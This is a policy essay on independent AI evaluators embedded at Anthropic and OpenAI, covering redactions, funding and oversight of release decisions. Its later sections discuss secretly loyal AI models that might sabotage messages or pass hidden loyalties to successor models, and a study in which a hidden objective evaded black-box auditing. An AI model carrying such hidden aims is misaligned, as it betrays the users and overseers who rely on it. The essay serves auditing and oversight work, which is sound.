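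The first major report showed how much redaction can matter. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could have helped other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew what they had to take on trust.

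On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 2026). Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

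Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can redact sensitive information, but METR can disclose that it did |
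| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an evaluator that an official had asked for softer answers about the president, a rule like this could keep the evaluator from reporting it. A law could fix this by barring labs from redacting any contact from officials about a model's answers.

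Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms seem better than in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security flaw, but the lab could also use the time to quietly remove a political slant before users learned of it.

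### Who pays, and who might capture them

METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models. It depends on donors, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Evaluators can become too close to a company without taking its money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR lacks legal power. But METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best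 evidence, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to play down.

The appeal process at OpenAI raises a similar concern. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee will receive Transluce's full findings. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, one of the two who do not, has chaired the safety committee, so the overlap may matter less there than on the foundation's full board.

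None of the published descriptions of these projects includes judging a model's political opinions in the evaluators' job, and private evaluators have no government power to demand changes. They therefore pose less risk of political control than a government director, but are less able to stop a dangerous release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

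Public money and a legal right of access could make evaluators less dependent on the labs but more dependent on officials. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would certify evaluators and could give them grants, so an official might threaten to withdraw an evaluator's certification to influence a lab. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal for government support by 15 December. A levy on the labs, distributed to evaluators by a fixed formula, would give both labs and officials less influence over individual evaluators. Certification should depend on technical skill and conflicts of interest, and evaluators should have a right to appeal decisions to a court.

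### Searching for hidden loyalties

Secret loyalty in AI models is a real security danger, and investigators cannot check for it without looking at the models' political behaviour. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a company executive or head of state could have models trained to secretly serve one person. Such models might later run military systems or pass the same loyalty on to models they help build. The paper recommends audits for secret loyalties, and a government that cared about its own survival would want them too.

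Finding a model's hidden aim seems to require more than the ability to question it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden, nonpolitical goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an overseer without inside access could miss a deliberately hidden loyalty.

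Testers can reduce the political risk by examining a model's actions before its opinions. They could have the model manage the email of two fictional rival politicians, then swap the names and check whether it leaks or sabotages messages to help one of them. A model that often criticised the president's policies would still pass if it served both politicians faithfully.

This would not catch everything, because a secretly loyal model might also slant its ordinary answers in favour of the person it serves. To detect that, testers would need to compare how it discusses different leaders. But an official who had asked a lab for softer answers could use the same test to check whether the lab had complied.

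The president's appointees should therefore not run the comparisons of models' answers to political questions. Inspectors who report to Congress could run them, or several private evaluators chosen by different parties. They could publish results for all the leading labs at the same time, withholding only the exact questions. Nobody should have the power to order retraining because of a political score. However, evidence that a model secretly acts for one person belongs on the list of dangers that can justify stopping a release. Splitting the work makes safety problems easier to miss, since the people studying a model's answers might not see the clue that another team found in its training data.

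### The power to stop a release

A firewall forbids certain requests, but a lab may still try to please anyone who can delay its next model. Anthropic's plan leaves more of this leverage in place than OpenAI's blueprint, which reduces it by denying CAISI a veto. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, a recommendation the lab could ignore would be poor protection.

A compromise would let the Office stop a release for ten days if the model failed a test for a listed danger, and require a judge's approval for any extension. The time limit alone would not remove the Office's leverage over the lab. If a new model brought in a hypothetical $20 million a day, an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost the lab $360 million, and a ten-day one would still cost $200 million. The other two requirements would matter more, since an official who only disliked the model's politics would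 have no failed test to justify a suspension and no judge's approval to extend it.

Congress would also have to make this procedure the only way to halt an American lab's release over these dangers. The requirement would also cover halts imposed by restricting foreigners' access, as the Commerce Department did in June. Officials would lose a fast but blunt tool, so the Office would need judges available at any hour.

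Models with downloadable weights justify a longer suspension because, unlike models that run only on a lab's own servers, they can't be withdrawn once people have copied them. But a longer suspension would give officials more leverage over the companies that publish their weights, and users can run and examine those companies' models without depending on the developer.
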